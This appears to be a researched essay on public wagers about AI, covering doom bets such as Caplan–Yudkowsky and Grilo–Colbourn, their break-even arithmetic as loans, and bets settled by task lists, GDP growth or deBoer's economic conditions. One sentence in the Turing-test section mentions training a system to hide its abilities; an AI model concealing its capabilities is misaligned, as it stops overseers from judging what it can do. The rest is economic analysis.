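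Hanson replied that bets like this would only reproduce interest rates. Giving someone an ounce of gold and getting two back after ten years is the same as lending gold at 7.2% a year, so people would compare the offer with other loans. Interest rates depend on how much people prefer to have things sooner, how much they trust borrowers, and any fear of doom, and Hanson saw no good way to separate these. Another reader noted that an old man who didn't care about his heirs would happily take the pessimist's side, because he expected to die before he had to pay. Yudkowsky later added a note to the post conceding Hanson's point.

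In Econlib (2012), the economist Garett Jones described an "uninsurance policy", under which a pessimist collects the premium now and pays out only if things turn out fine. He guessed that a pessimist who took $1 today might have to promise $2 in twelve years if she could offer collateral, and $4 if she couldn't, which amounts to 5.9% or 12.2% a year. The difference reflects counterparty risk, since an optimist who would accept a certain $2 should also accept a 50% chance of $4. Jones thought the pessimist's main obstacle was her own trustworthiness. When LessWrong readers discussed his proposal in *Betting on bad futures*, one commented that believing in doom next year is itself a sign that a person shouldn't be lent money.

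### Three bets

In January 2017 Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100 by PayPal. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan published the detailed terms, which Yudkowsky wrote. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". People who survive only as computer uploads don't count. Caplan also wins if somebody deliberately uses an obedient AI to end the world. Neither man may argue that the world is a simulation, or that a hidden AI has tricked everyone into thinking the world survived. If Yudkowsky dies, his main heir takes on the debt, provided the inheritance is worth more than $200.

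Yudkowsky explained in the comments that the bet had begun as a joke. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars, one against the Go-playing program AlphaGo and one against Trump, while Caplan had won all of his. So he asked Caplan to bet on the survival of the world, hoping that Caplan would win again and he would lose again. He warned readers that the bet did not necessarily express a firm belief. A commenter recalled an earlier, smaller bet, in which he paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 for a promise of $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds a superintelligent AI with the wrong aims and the world survives it.

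The second bet was a hundred times larger. Vasco Grilo, an effective altruist, had given 78% of his donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but he had come to think animal welfare was a better cause. He wanted to raise more money for it by betting with someone very worried about AI. Greg Colbourn, an investor, thought AGI was at most five years away and would probably kill everyone. For nearly a year he had been offering on X to take money immediately and repay double in five years, for stakes of up to $250,000. One person had accepted, for about $30.

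*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) sets out the terms of their bet. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay Grilo, or an organisation he names, €20,000, adjusted for American inflation since April 2024. The payment is due in January 2028. At the time, Grilo chose The Humane League, an animal charity, to receive it.

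Colbourn had also tried to interest Caplan, but didn't succeed until 2026. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced that he had paid "Greg Colburn" (his spelling) $250. Colbourn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030. Caplan called these the same terms as his 2017 bet with Yudkowsky, but he would now double his money in under four years instead of almost thirteen. He thought believers in doom should also prefer the new bet, because AI had advanced much faster since 2017 than most people expected. Before Colbourn, none of Yudkowsky's many followers had made the same bet with Caplan.

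### The pessimist's break-even probability

To find how likely doom must be for the pessimist to profit, suppose she receives $1 now and owes $*R* after *T* years if the world survives, with both sums adjusted for inflation. Let *r* be the yearly return on her savings after inflation, and *q* her probability that the world ends before she has to pay.

A dollar saved today grows to (1 + *r*)^*T* dollars by the deadline, so a debt of $*R* on that date costs her *R*/(1 + *r*)^*T* in today's money. She has to pay it only if the world survives, which has probability 1 − *q*. She breaks even when the dollar she receives equals the expected cost:

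1 = (1 − *q*) × *R* / (1 + *r*)^*T*, so *q* = 1 − (1 + *r*)^*T* / *R*.

All three bets have *R* = 2. At a 5% annual return, savings grow by a factor of about 1.88 over the 12.9 years of the 2017 bet, so *q* = 1 − 1.88/2, or about 6%. Over the 3.67 years of Grilo's bet, they grow by a factor of 1.20, so *q* is about 40%.

| Bet | Years | Yearly interest, after inflation | Break-even if savings earn 2% | Break-even at 5% | Break-even at 10% |
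|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Yudkowsky, 2017 | 12.9 | 5.5% | 35% | 6% | below zero |
| Grilo–Colbourn, 2024 | 3.67 | 21% | 46% | 40% | 29% |
| Caplan–Colbourn, 2026 | under 4 | about 20% | about 46% | about 40% | about 28% |

A figure below zero means that the pessimist would profit by investing the optimist's money even if she were sure of survival. The table shows that the result depends heavily on the return on savings, which has nothing to do with AI. To break even, Yudkowsky needed a 35% chance of doom if his savings earned 2% but only 6% if they earned 5%, and few people can predict their returns that precisely.

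Colbourn's beliefs are even harder to infer from his bet. He gave himself about a 50% chance of never having to repay Grilo, above the 40% he needed for the bet to be worthwhile at a 5% return. But he also said he expected his start-up shares and cryptocurrency to more than double by the deadline if the world survived. Someone who expects that could profit from borrowing on these terms even with no risk of extinction. We therefore can't conclude from the bet alone that he gave extinction by 2028 at least a 40% chance, although he did say something close to that.

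### The optimist's side

Before he paid, Grilo compared the bet with leaving his money invested. He keeps his savings in a fund that tracks shares around the world, and global shares returned about 5% a year after inflation between 1900 and 2022. At that rate, his €10,000 would have grown to about €12,000 over 3.67 years. Colbourn had promised €20,000, so to match the fund Grilo needed to receive, on average, at least 60% of what he was owed. He expected to receive 90%, based on what he knew of Colbourn and his finances.

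From this he estimated that the bet would raise an extra €8,000 for animal charities, which is the expected €18,000 minus the €10,000 he had given up. By his own reasoning, that estimate is too high, because the €10,000 would have grown in the meantime. Compared with leaving the money in shares, the expected gain is about €6,000. He also had to assume that animal charities would use money about as well in 2028 as in 2024. He based this on a forecast by Lewis Bollard, who oversees farm-animal grants at the foundation Open Philanthropy.

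The calculation doesn't depend on Grilo's probability of doom. He put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year, but he would still have needed Colbourn to repay 60% if he had put it at one in ten. Extinction would make his shares worthless too, so he only had to compare what he would have in the worlds where people survive. Caplan noticed something similar in 2017. He would have been happy to give Yudkowsky the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, since he couldn't collect in any of those cases. Accepting a prepaid bet shows that an optimist likes the rate of return and trusts the borrower, but it shows that he thinks the world is safe only if he would otherwise have spent the money before the end.

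### The loan objection

Commenting on Caplan's announcement in 2017, Sumner asked, "How is this different from any other loan?" Nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. He thought the bet was a sensible way for two well-known thinkers to put their predictions on record, but that without the publicity it was just a loan.

The algebra supports him. Suppose the pessimist can borrow a dollar from a bank at a real interest rate of *i* and repay everything at the end. She expects to repay (1 − *q*)(1 + *i*)^*T* to the bank, or (1 − *q*)*R* to the optimist. The factor 1 − *q* cancels, so the bet is the cheaper way to raise money only if *R* is less than (1 + *i*)^*T*. Her probability of doom affects how much she should want to borrow, but not whom she should borrow from. The 2017 bet was cheaper than a bank loan only if the bank would have charged her more than 5.5%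 a year after inflation. Caplan described that bet as mainly a prediction that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, because otherwise he could have doubled his money without Yudkowsky.

The break-even formula is still correct, but it compares the bet with doing nothing, and a pessimist with good credit has better options. The blog post *Loans are bets on doom* suggests that landowners who want to make such a bet should look for a balloon mortgage, a loan on which the borrower repays most or all of the money at the end. Few banks still offer these, because they contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

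In 2022 a LessWrong user, DirectedEvolution, compared Yudkowsky's terms with a 13-year loan at 6%. On $100 Yudkowsky would owe the bank $213, slightly more than the $200 he owes Caplan, so the bet looked like a fairly cheap loan. That comparison leaves out inflation. Yudkowsky's $200 rises with prices, so at 2% annual inflation he would owe about $259. DirectedEvolution first suggested raising the repayment, to $400 for example, so that the part above normal interest would measure belief. He later withdrew the suggestion because a pessimist who can borrow more cheaply from a bank will do that instead. He emailed this objection to Caplan, who replied that he knew all this and had taken the best odds he could get.

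The bet between Grilo and Colbourn, at 21% a year, was much more exposed to the objection. Zach Stein-Perlman, a commenter on Grilo's post, said Colbourn could do strictly better by borrowing the €10,000, giving it to PauseAI and repaying perhaps €15,000 after four years. In his view, four-year personal loans were already a market for this bet.

### Colbourn's replies

Colbourn answered that he couldn't get a personal loan. He owned a house in Manchester and had substantial investments, but his only income was irregular and came from letting the house on Airbnb. A lender had already refused him a mortgage on it. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate wasn't guaranteed to stay below 15%.

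This is a good reply about bank loans, but not about cryptocurrency loans. Grilo argued that a pessimist should borrow from banks until their terms become as bad as those of the available bets, and then do both. Someone whom banks refuse is already at that point, and the break-even formula describes her position fairly well. But even at 15% a year, a cryptocurrency loan of €10,000 would have grown to only about €16,700 by January 2028, well short of €20,000 plus inflation. In return for the higher price, Colbourn was safe from a forced sale. Cryptocurrency lenders sell the borrower's collateral if its value falls too far, and cryptocurrency prices often halve. He also said that he wanted to show publicly how serious he was, which a bank loan would not do.

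He also replied that money for campaigning is worth far more now than later. Before the bet, he told Grilo that $10,000 for PauseAI in 2024 would do much more good than $19,000 at the end of 2027. Repaying double would be a trivial cost if the campaign helped to prevent a catastrophe. He gave much the same answer to a commenter who couldn't see why anyone would take a bet that leaves him either dead or in debt.

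That explains why a sensible person might accept such terms, but it makes the bet even less useful as a measure of his beliefs. Colbourn reckons that a dollar in 2024 does at least 1.9 times as much good as one at the end of 2027. If 1.9 replaces the growth of savings in the break-even formula, the break-even probability of the world ending is 1 − 1.9/2, or 5%. A campaigner who shared Colbourn's view of PauseAI's needs could have taken Grilo's money while believing the world would almost certainly survive until 2028.

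Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who expected AGI soon, gave a related reason for staying out of such bets. He wrote on LessWrong in 2020 that money mattered to him only until the point of no return, after which nobody can change how AI turns out. That point may come years before anyone dies. Repaying a debt after it would hardly matter to him, but a bank loan would give him the same advantage at lower interest. He added that he already had enough money for his research and would need a great deal more to do much more good.

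### Locked-up money

The pessimist may not be able to benefit from the money she receives. In February 2023 the LessWrong user lsusr argued that Yudkowsky couldn't, in *The Caplan-Yudkowsky End-of-the-World Bet Scheme Doesn't Actually Work*. An extra $100 benefits him only if he spends or invests it. Investing it is pointless if he keeps the money only when the world ends. If he spends it and still has enough savings to repay Caplan, he could have spent those savings without making a bet. The $100 lets him spend more than he otherwise could only if he has already spent everything else he owns, in which case Caplan shouldn't expect to be repaid.

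A commenter replied that people don't plan their finances so starkly. Everyone keeps some savings against bad luck, and with $100 more Yudkowsky could spend a little more and still have slightly larger savings. He could earn the $200 shortly before the deadline if the world still seemed likely to survive. The commenter thought that, for sums that are small compared with his income, the bet is worthwhile if he gives doom more than a 50% chance, though accounting for interest would lower that figure. The reply works because the pessimist is borrowing against future wages, which she otherwise couldn't spend early without a lender. It works less well for large bets, which she could repay only by saving for years towards a future she doesn't expect to see.

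Yudkowsky warned Colbourn that he would gain nothing financially if he had to lock up the money he might owe. Suppose Colbourn has €20,000 and puts it all in a locked account as security, in return for €10,000 for PauseAI. If the world survives, he will have nothing left. He would do better to give PauseAI €10,000 of his own money, because it would get the same amount and he would still have the other €10,000 whatever happens.

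Colbourn answered that he gave the world about a 50% chance of lasting more than five years, so he planned to keep about half his wealth for the long term anyway and could pledge some of that. But he could also donate some of that half directly, which would cost him one euro for each euro donated instead of two. His answer works only if his savings are in something he can't sell in part. A house is the best example because, as a reader of Jones's proposal pointed out in 2012, its owner can pledge it and still live in it or rent it out.

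### Getting repaid

The optimist may not be repaid, because the more certain a pessimist is of doom, the less reason she has to save for the repayment. One commenter on Grilo's bet doubted that such a pessimist could accept the terms in good faith. On this view, if she thinks the world is almost certainly lost but that money might slightly improve its chances, she should spend everything on improving them and worry about her reputation only in the unlikely event that she survives. Colbourn rejected this reasoning. He said that people who use up shared resources for short-term gain had caused much of the danger from AI, and that he valued his reputation more than the sums at stake.

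Grilo considered whether Colbourn might withhold the money to spend it on AI safety. He thought this unlikely because he expected the world to look about as risky in 2027 as it did in 2024, so Colbourn would be no more desperate. Colbourn also expected to be worth between $500,000 and $100 million by 2027, and €20,000 is small by comparison. That made him more likely to pay, but it also makes the bet a weaker sign of his conviction.

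For larger bets, Colbourn looked for something stronger than his word and found a drawback in each method:

- **His house.** He offered it as collateral, but someone who had consulted a lawyer told him that the contract probably couldn't be enforced. Another participant warned that a court might treat the deal as gambling, or as a mortgage that broke the lending rules. He thought it might be simplest to write an ordinary loan, since surely every contract already excuses people who are extinct.
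- **Escrow.** Both sides must trust whoever holds the stakes, and the money sits idle. The cost can be large over a long period. Warren Buffett made a famous ten-year bet through Long Bets in 2008, and *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* estimates that leaving the stakes with the organisation would have cost about $800,000 in lost returns. Buffett had them invested instead.
- **A smart contract.** This is a program that holds cryptocurrency and releases it automatically. The pessimist would have to deposit far more than she owed, in case prices crashed.

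Sending the money to charities was easier. Grilo said that paying PauseAI felt much like making a large donation, which he was used to, and that this helped him justify the agreement to his family. In March 2025 another donor avoided the word "bet" and used a deed for a conditional gift. The donor gave $5,000 to PauseAI's American branch, and Colbourn promised $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, adjusted for inflation, provided that more than a billion biological humans were alive on each date. The return is again about 20% a year. Paying in two instalments reduces the donor's risk, because the first recovers more than half of the money, and if Colbourn misses it the donor finds out early. The donor published a template for others, with a warning that it might not be legally enforceable.

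### Betting on a pause

A more recent proposal on LessWrong tries to avoid both the loan objection and the unpaid debt. The pessimist bets that governments will act to slow AI down, for example by temporarily banning new data centres. If they do, she wins and expects to live long enough to enjoy the money. If they don't, she loses her stake, but the money is worth less to her because she expects the world to end soon. She can therefore accept odds that other traders would refuse, and she can bet against anyone who doubts that the ban will pass, even if they aren't optimistic about AI.

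Readers found it difficult to say when money would be most valuable to her. If she wants it for AI safety work, it may matter most if a ban narrowly fails and campaigners need to try again, and little once a very good law has passed. In that case she might do better to bet against the ban. Her stake also gives other people a reason to obstruct the policy she wants, and it ties up money she could have given to the campaign. If many pessimists traded this way, they would push the price above the real chance of a ban and mislead anyone who read it as a probability.

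## How is a disagreement about AI turned into a bet that can be settled?

Before two people bet on "AGI by 2030", they need to agree on how to tell whether it has happened. Otherwise, one may be thinking of a system that passes every professional exam and the other of a system that can run a company, and the loser can always say she meant something else. Metaculus has written detailed definitions for its own questions, but most bettors replace the term with either a list of tasks for AI to perform or an official statistic that should move if AI transforms the economy.

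The claim people bet on can be very different from the belief they disagreed about. In an exchange on Astral Codex Ten, one person defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance by 2027. Someone replied by asking for a bet at 3 to 1, the odds that match 25%, that total employment in knowledge-based fields would fall by 5% by the end of 2027. But an AI system may be intelligent enough to do a job for years before anyone loses that job to it, so a person can consistently give the first claim a 25% chance and the second almost none.

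### Lists of tasks

In the first wager on Long Bets, made in 2002, Mitch Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil $10,000 that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. In that test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine tries to pass as human in a typed conversation. Turing had left the details open, so the two men supplied them. Three judges each interview one machine and three people, for two hours each. The machine must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four by how human they seem, and the machine's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people. The combined $20,000 goes to the winner's charity.

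The bet is still open, but fooling a judge is now an odd test for a machine, because a system could fail by knowing too much or answering too fast. The result therefore depends partly on whether anyone trains a system to hide its abilities, and on whether someone organises the 24 hours of interviews the bet requires.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubts that current methods will produce AGI, prefers a longer list of tasks. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, challenged Musk over his views on AI's future. In December 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI. Their article, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027*, lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by then.

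Four of the ten tasks are ones we might expect an ordinary adult to manage: following a new film, understanding a new novel, writing accurate short biographies, and learning almost any new video game within hours. Two need an expert: writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and reliably producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The last four would stretch the most capable people alive: writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

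If AI manages eight, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Brundage needs to be at least 91% sure of winning to justify these odds. Marcus asked readers not to infer his beliefs from them. Each man promised to donate his stake whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity.

Brundage can't win on the six easier tasks alone. A commenter pointed out that producing the books, screenplays and discoveries would take something close to superintelligence, and that Marcus had probably got a good deal. AI could match most professionals, which many people would call AGI, and Brundage would still lose. In another way the list is too easy for AI, because it leaves out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Marcus had included these in earlier proposals, but neither man wanted the result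 to depend on advances in robotics.

The judges, whom both men must approve, have to decide what is technically feasible at modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task. This prevents Marcus from winning just because no company expected to profit from automating obituaries, but the judges may have to rule on a system that nobody has built. Benchmarks, like some of the milestones in a 2022 bet offered by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, require less judgment, but a system that scores well on them may not do as well at real work.

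In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. His position has improved a great deal since. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #189* that OpenAI published solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics in one week of October 2026, after an average of about three hours' computing on each. These solutions are relevant to two of the bet's four hardest tasks, the proofs and the discoveries, although there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics and the judges would have to decide whether a theorem qualifies. In *AI #191*, he reports that 58% of Anthropic's staff expect its Claude models to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel by 2027, and he thinks nearly all of the staff should expect this.

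If the judges accept both tasks, Brundage needs AI to complete all six of the easier ones, or to make up for a failure with prizeworthy writing. Several of the six allow almost no mistakes. With a year left, much of the doubt is about how strictly the judges will read words like "reliably".

### The August 2026 growth bet

A bet about AI can be settled using GDP, which government statisticians already publish, so nobody has to make a subjective judgment such as whether a screenplay is good. On 14 August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll proposed a bet on X about whether AI would soon cause explosive growth. Two days later five people had agreed on terms, which are on Moll's website as *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). They made three separate bets so that nobody is liable for anyone else's debt.

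| Expects explosive growth | Stake | Doubts it | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

MacAskill is a philosopher who helped found effective altruism. His side stakes $60,000 in total against $240,000, which implies a probability of 20%. It wins if, in any quarter through 2033, American GDP per person after inflation is at least 15% above the highest figure for any quarter at least a year earlier. At 2% a year, a fairly normal rate, that much growth takes seven years.

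Experts disagree enough to make such a bet possible. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) contrast the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to American GDP over ten years, with people who find growth of over 30% a year plausible. (This is Anson Ho, not the Ho who made the bet.) Alex Tabarrok, who called bets a tax on bullshit, wrote in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) that neither side was bullshitting in this one, though he would side with Moll.

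The peak rule stops a recovery from counting as a boom. Suppose GDP per person stands at 100, a pandemic cuts it to 85, and a year later it is back to 98. It has grown by 15.3% in a year, but people are still poorer than before the pandemic, so MacAskill's side doesn't win. The rule makes the bet harder for them to win after any slump. Starting from 85, GDP per person would have to grow by 35% for them to win within a year.

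Another clause defines "per capita" as counting only humans. Suppose America has 340 million people, its output rises by 30%, and its statisticians decide to include 100 million AI workers in the population. Output per head would then rise by less than 1%. Without this clause, people who had bet on AI would lose even though it had succeeded.

The bettors also agreed not to put their stakes in escrow, and rely instead on one another's reputations. Ho has staked $200,000 to win $50,000. If he could otherwise earn 5% a year, leaving his stake until early 2034 in an account that only kept pace with inflation would cost him about $87,000, which is more than he can win.

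Other clauses deal with the statistics. If a first estimate shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors wait for the third estimate, and once they have settled, later revisions don't reopen the bet. If the government stops publishing the figures, a neutral arbiter decides. In a smaller bet, described in *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$* (Grilo, 2025), Vasco Grilo will donate $2,000 to a cause of Manheim's choice if American unemployment averages more than 8% in 2027, and Manheim will donate $1,000 to a cause of Grilo's choice if it doesn't. In the comments on the post, they discussed what to do if officials stopped collecting the data for political reasons or changed the definition of unemployment.

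Neither bet requires AI to be the cause. This hardly matters for 15% growth, since it is difficult to think of anything else that could produce it. It matters much more for 8% unemployment, because a pandemic pushed the average US rate above that level in 2020. A high threshold makes it less likely that an unrelated event will decide the bet, but it also excludes some large changes. MacAskill would owe Moll $10,000 even if US GDP per person grew by 14% a year for seven years, which would make it two and a half times as high.

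GDP may also fail to capture what AI does. Caplan has another bet on output, staking $5,000 against $1,000. A reader of his newsletter, Bet On It, asked what would happen if AI made goods so cheap that the official figures hardly rose. The reply was that the bet concerns real output, not its price in dollars. That helps, but statisticians weight each product by how much people spend on it, so something that becomes nearly free may count for little however much people use it. Barnett's 2023 bet with Ted Sanders partly addresses this by also counting energy use. Barnett wins if either world output or world energy use exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30% in any year before 2043.

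Caplan then made a similar bet with Barnett but left out energy. He thinks a shortage of permits and other bottlenecks will hold growth back however clever AI becomes. In Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, he asks how output could "more than double in a year" when a building permit takes a decade, though Barnett needs only 30% growth to win.

### DeBoer's seventeen conditions

In February 2026 the writer Fredrik deBoer, a sceptic, used economic statistics to define a bet that the economy would stay basically normal for three years, which he proposed in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*. Kling's *AI and the Economy* quotes his reason, which is that terms like AGI have no scientific definition, so people can keep changing what counts. The stake was $5,000, according to a passage a reader quoted on Astral Codex Ten. DeBoer wins only if every statement below is true on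 14 February 2029. The prices come from Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"*, where people trade on each condition separately.

| Condition for the United States | Price, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Unemployment is 18% or lower | 89% |
| At least 68% of people aged 25–54 are in the labour force | 87% |
| No official occupational category has lost half its jobs | 71% |
| GDP is between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level | 86% |
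| Productivity has grown by at most 8% in any year and 20% over three | 78% |
| The S&P 500 share index is between 60% below and 225% above its February 2026 level | 87% |
| Inflation has averaged between −2% and 18% a year | 89% |
| The median Fortune 500 profit margin is between 2% and 35% | 88% |
| The five largest companies make up at most 65% of the S&P 500 | 91% |
| Employment in professional and business services is down by at most 35% | 87% |
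| Combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers is down by at most 45% | 85% |
| The median real wage in computing and mathematics is down by at most 60% | 92% |
| Graduates earn at least 30% more than people with only a high-school education | 87% |
| The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, is below 0.60 | 92% |
| The top 1% receive less than 35% of income | 85% |
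| The top 0.1% own less than 30% of wealth | 87% |
| Median household income has fallen by at most 40% relative to the mean | 89% |

DeBoer wins only if every condition holds, though most of the limits are so wide that each seems almost certain to hold. If the conditions were independent, his chance would be the product of the 17 prices, or 8%. They aren't independent, because one upheaval would probably break several at once. If they always failed together, his chance would equal that of the least likely condition, 71%. Soon after the offer, traders on Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander* put his chance at 60%, and Manifold later showed 61%. Kling also guessed about 60%, though he expects many or all of the conditions to fail within six to eight years. An AI commenter running on Claude Opus 4.6 argued for 85% to 90%.

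The condition about occupations is the weakest because deBoer didn't define "category". The Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts jobs into 23 major groups, and none of those is likely to halve in three years. It also lists more than 800 detailed occupations, including interpreters and translators, who are already exposed to AI. If each of 800 occupations had an independent 0.1% chance of halving, the chance that at least one halves would be 1 − 0.999^800, or 55%. If detailed occupations count as categories, deBoer would then probably lose even if AI changed little. Kling thought it rash to risk the bet on some tiny sub-category that might go from 200,000 jobs to 100,000.

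Another trader complained that GDP could rise by nearly 35% in three years, about 10% a year, and deBoer would still win. He overlooked the bet's 20% limit on productivity growth, which that much GDP growth would far exceed unless people worked many more hours. If working hours stayed steady, GDP growth of about 6.3% a year would be enough to break the limit, so deBoer's bet is easier for a believer in AI to win than MacAskill's. Readers also thought the 18% unemployment threshold was absurdly high. DeBoer replied under Kling's post that unemployment had reached 15% only five years earlier, for reasons unrelated to AI, and that he had struggled to find thresholds that no ordinary catastrophe would cross.

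Alexander turned down the three-year bet but offered to make the same one for 2036. Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* quotes his explanation that AGI will most likely arrive early in the next decade and that such large economic changes could follow some years later. According to TBPN's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), deBoer saw the longer period as a typical retreat from a bold claim to an easier one to defend.

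DeBoer's suspicion is partly understandable, since Alexander had helped to write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses humans within months of that date. But if each man was to stake $5,000, Alexander's refusal shows only that he thought disruption by February 2029 was less than 50% likely, as the dates he gave already implied. DeBoer would have learned more by offering odds, as Moll did. At 4 to 1, Alexander would have had to decide whether the chance was above 20%.

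In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, from June 2026, Alexander predicts that superhuman AI will probably arrive before businesses have finished adopting AI of roughly human ability. If he is right, economic statistics could still look normal when somebody builds a superintelligence. A bet on GDP is partly a bet on how quickly firms and regulators change their habits, so people who agree about the technology may take opposite sides.

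DeBoer resented having to bet, which he called in his subtitle "the only way to get anybody to take skepticism seriously anymore". He thinks people who make extraordinary claims should bear the burden of proof, but in his view journalists accept predictions of a world without work on no evidence. He wants them to show what AI is doing now and stop predicting. One of his readers argued that the betting norm came from professional traders, who are reasonably suspicious of colleagues who won't bet, and that it was unfair to impose it on normal people.

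This reader has a point that Tabarrok's tax should fall on whoever makes the bold claim. Here deBoer, who made the modest claim, volunteered to pay it and drafted the 17 conditions. But the reader's own rule can't settle a disagreement about the next three years, and the assumption he calls safest, that "tomorrow will be mostly like today", is also a prediction. Another reader said he didn't care whether the two men put up any money. He valued the list of conditions because he could see from it exactly what deBoer expected.

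### A bet on a crash

Some sceptics bet on the AI industry's finances instead of its effect on everyone else. Remmelt, a user of the EA Forum, offered to bet $3,125 against $25,000 on an AI crash. He said these odds implied a 12.5% chance, though by the usual formula they imply 11.1%. Elsewhere he had guessed 40% for that year, and when asked why he offered such poor odds, he said he wanted to profit. A user called Marcus (not Gary Marcus) disagreed with him, and they agreed on a bet that runs until the end of 2026.

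A bet on a "crash" needs a clear definition as much as a bet on "AGI" does. Remmelt admitted that his 40% estimate was based on his own sense of what a crash looks like, and that he would lower it for a bet settled by a few fixed measures. He also noticed that Metaculus forecasters used a much stricter standard than he did.

Remmelt will probably lose his bet, since AI spending was still growing in October 2026, according to Mowshowitz. A crash in December is still possible because share prices can fall much faster than spending. If Remmelt loses, that would show only that investors hadn't given up on the industry by the deadline, not that its spending will pay off.

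### What are winnings worth after AGI?

A person who correctly predicts that AI will transform the world may find that her prize is hardly worth having. If everyone becomes ten times richer, an extra $1,000 matters much less to her. Suppose she stakes $*a* to win $*b*, and let *v* be the value to her of a dollar in the transformed world, compared with a dollar in an ordinary one. She breaks even at the probability *p* for which

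*p* × *v* × *b* = (1 − *p*) × *a*, so *p* = *a* / (*a* + *vb*).

At the 4-to-1 odds of the August growth bet, this gives:

| Value of a dollar after the transformation | Probability she needs at 4 to 1 | Odds she needs if she believes 20% |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 20% | 4 to 1 |
| One half | 33% | 8 to 1 |
| One quarter | 50% | 16 to 1 |
| One tenth | 71% | 40 to 1 |

Money would be worth less to the believer if he won, so an onlooker who infers a 20% probability from the odds may badly underestimate his confidence. The doubter can offer longer odds because he would pay only if the believer were right, when money would be worth less to him too. If both sides expect a dollar to lose three quarters of its value in that case, 16 to 1 is as fair to them as 4 to 1 would otherwise be.

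The drop in a dollar's value depends on how rich people become. If each doubling of wealth matters equally to a bettor, the value of a dollar to her is inversely proportional to her wealth. A 15% rise in wealth cuts that value to about 87 cents, so she needs a probability of 22%, only slightly more than the original 20%. But a year of 15% growth would probably be followed by more, and someone who expects to be ten times richer soon afterwards should already care less about a dollar today.

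The August bettors adjust their stakes for consumer prices. This protects the winner against inflation, but not against the money mattering less because everyone is richer. Caplan and Barnett tied their stakes to share prices instead. If Barnett wins, Caplan will pay him whatever $2,000 of S&P 500 shares bought in July 2023 are then worth. If Barnett loses, he will pay Caplan the value of $500 of the same shares. Caplan explained that if Barnett is right, $2,000 in cash will be "a trivial sum in 2043". Shares solve the problem only if the owners of large listed companies get a good part of the new wealth. Someone who expects that can buy shares without finding an opponent, and if she already owns many, a $5,000 bet like deBoer's adds little to what she stands to gain.

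Giving the winnings to charity doesn't necessarily help. If MacAskill wins, Moll will choose a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks and send it the $40,000. A LessWrong user offered a similar bet on whether superintelligent AI would exist by the end of 2028, and argued that charitable money should do about as much good whichever side won, and that a later deadline could make up for any difference. A critic replied that the point of no return would probably come before forecasters agreed that superintelligence existed, and compared the offer to a bet on nuclear war. The user preferred to compare it to the Cuban missile crisis, when war could still be prevented. If the critic is right, Moll's $40,000 could reach its charity too late to do much good, and MacAskill should have asked for longer odds.

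## What did the settled AI bets show?

Most public bets on AI still have years to run, but four from the early 2020s have a clear result, including one that isn't formally over. Each began as a disagreement about how soon AI would manage some task, and each time the result went against the person who expected slower progress.

### Seven milestones by 2026

In April 2022 a LessWrong user called on the leaders of effective altruism to "pull the short-timelines fire alarm". The user thought there was a more than 30% chance that AI was three to seven years from being extremely dangerous. Barnett and Besiroglu replied in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* that this was strongly overstated and might push those leaders to act hastily. They listed seven milestones and offered to bet up to $1,000, at even odds, that AI would reach no more than one of them before 1 January 2026.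 They also offered the bet with a 2030 deadline, but anyone who took that version would have to stake $3 to win $1.

Barnett later went through the list and found something wrong with nearly every item.

| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects | Guessing alone scores 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
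| A training run on $1 billion of hardware, or one of more than 10^30 calculations | The computing used was doubling every six months, which would easily be enough if it continued |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems are routine |
| Over 80% of the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt | Incorrect programs could pass its checks |
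| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold was probably easier than he had been led to think |
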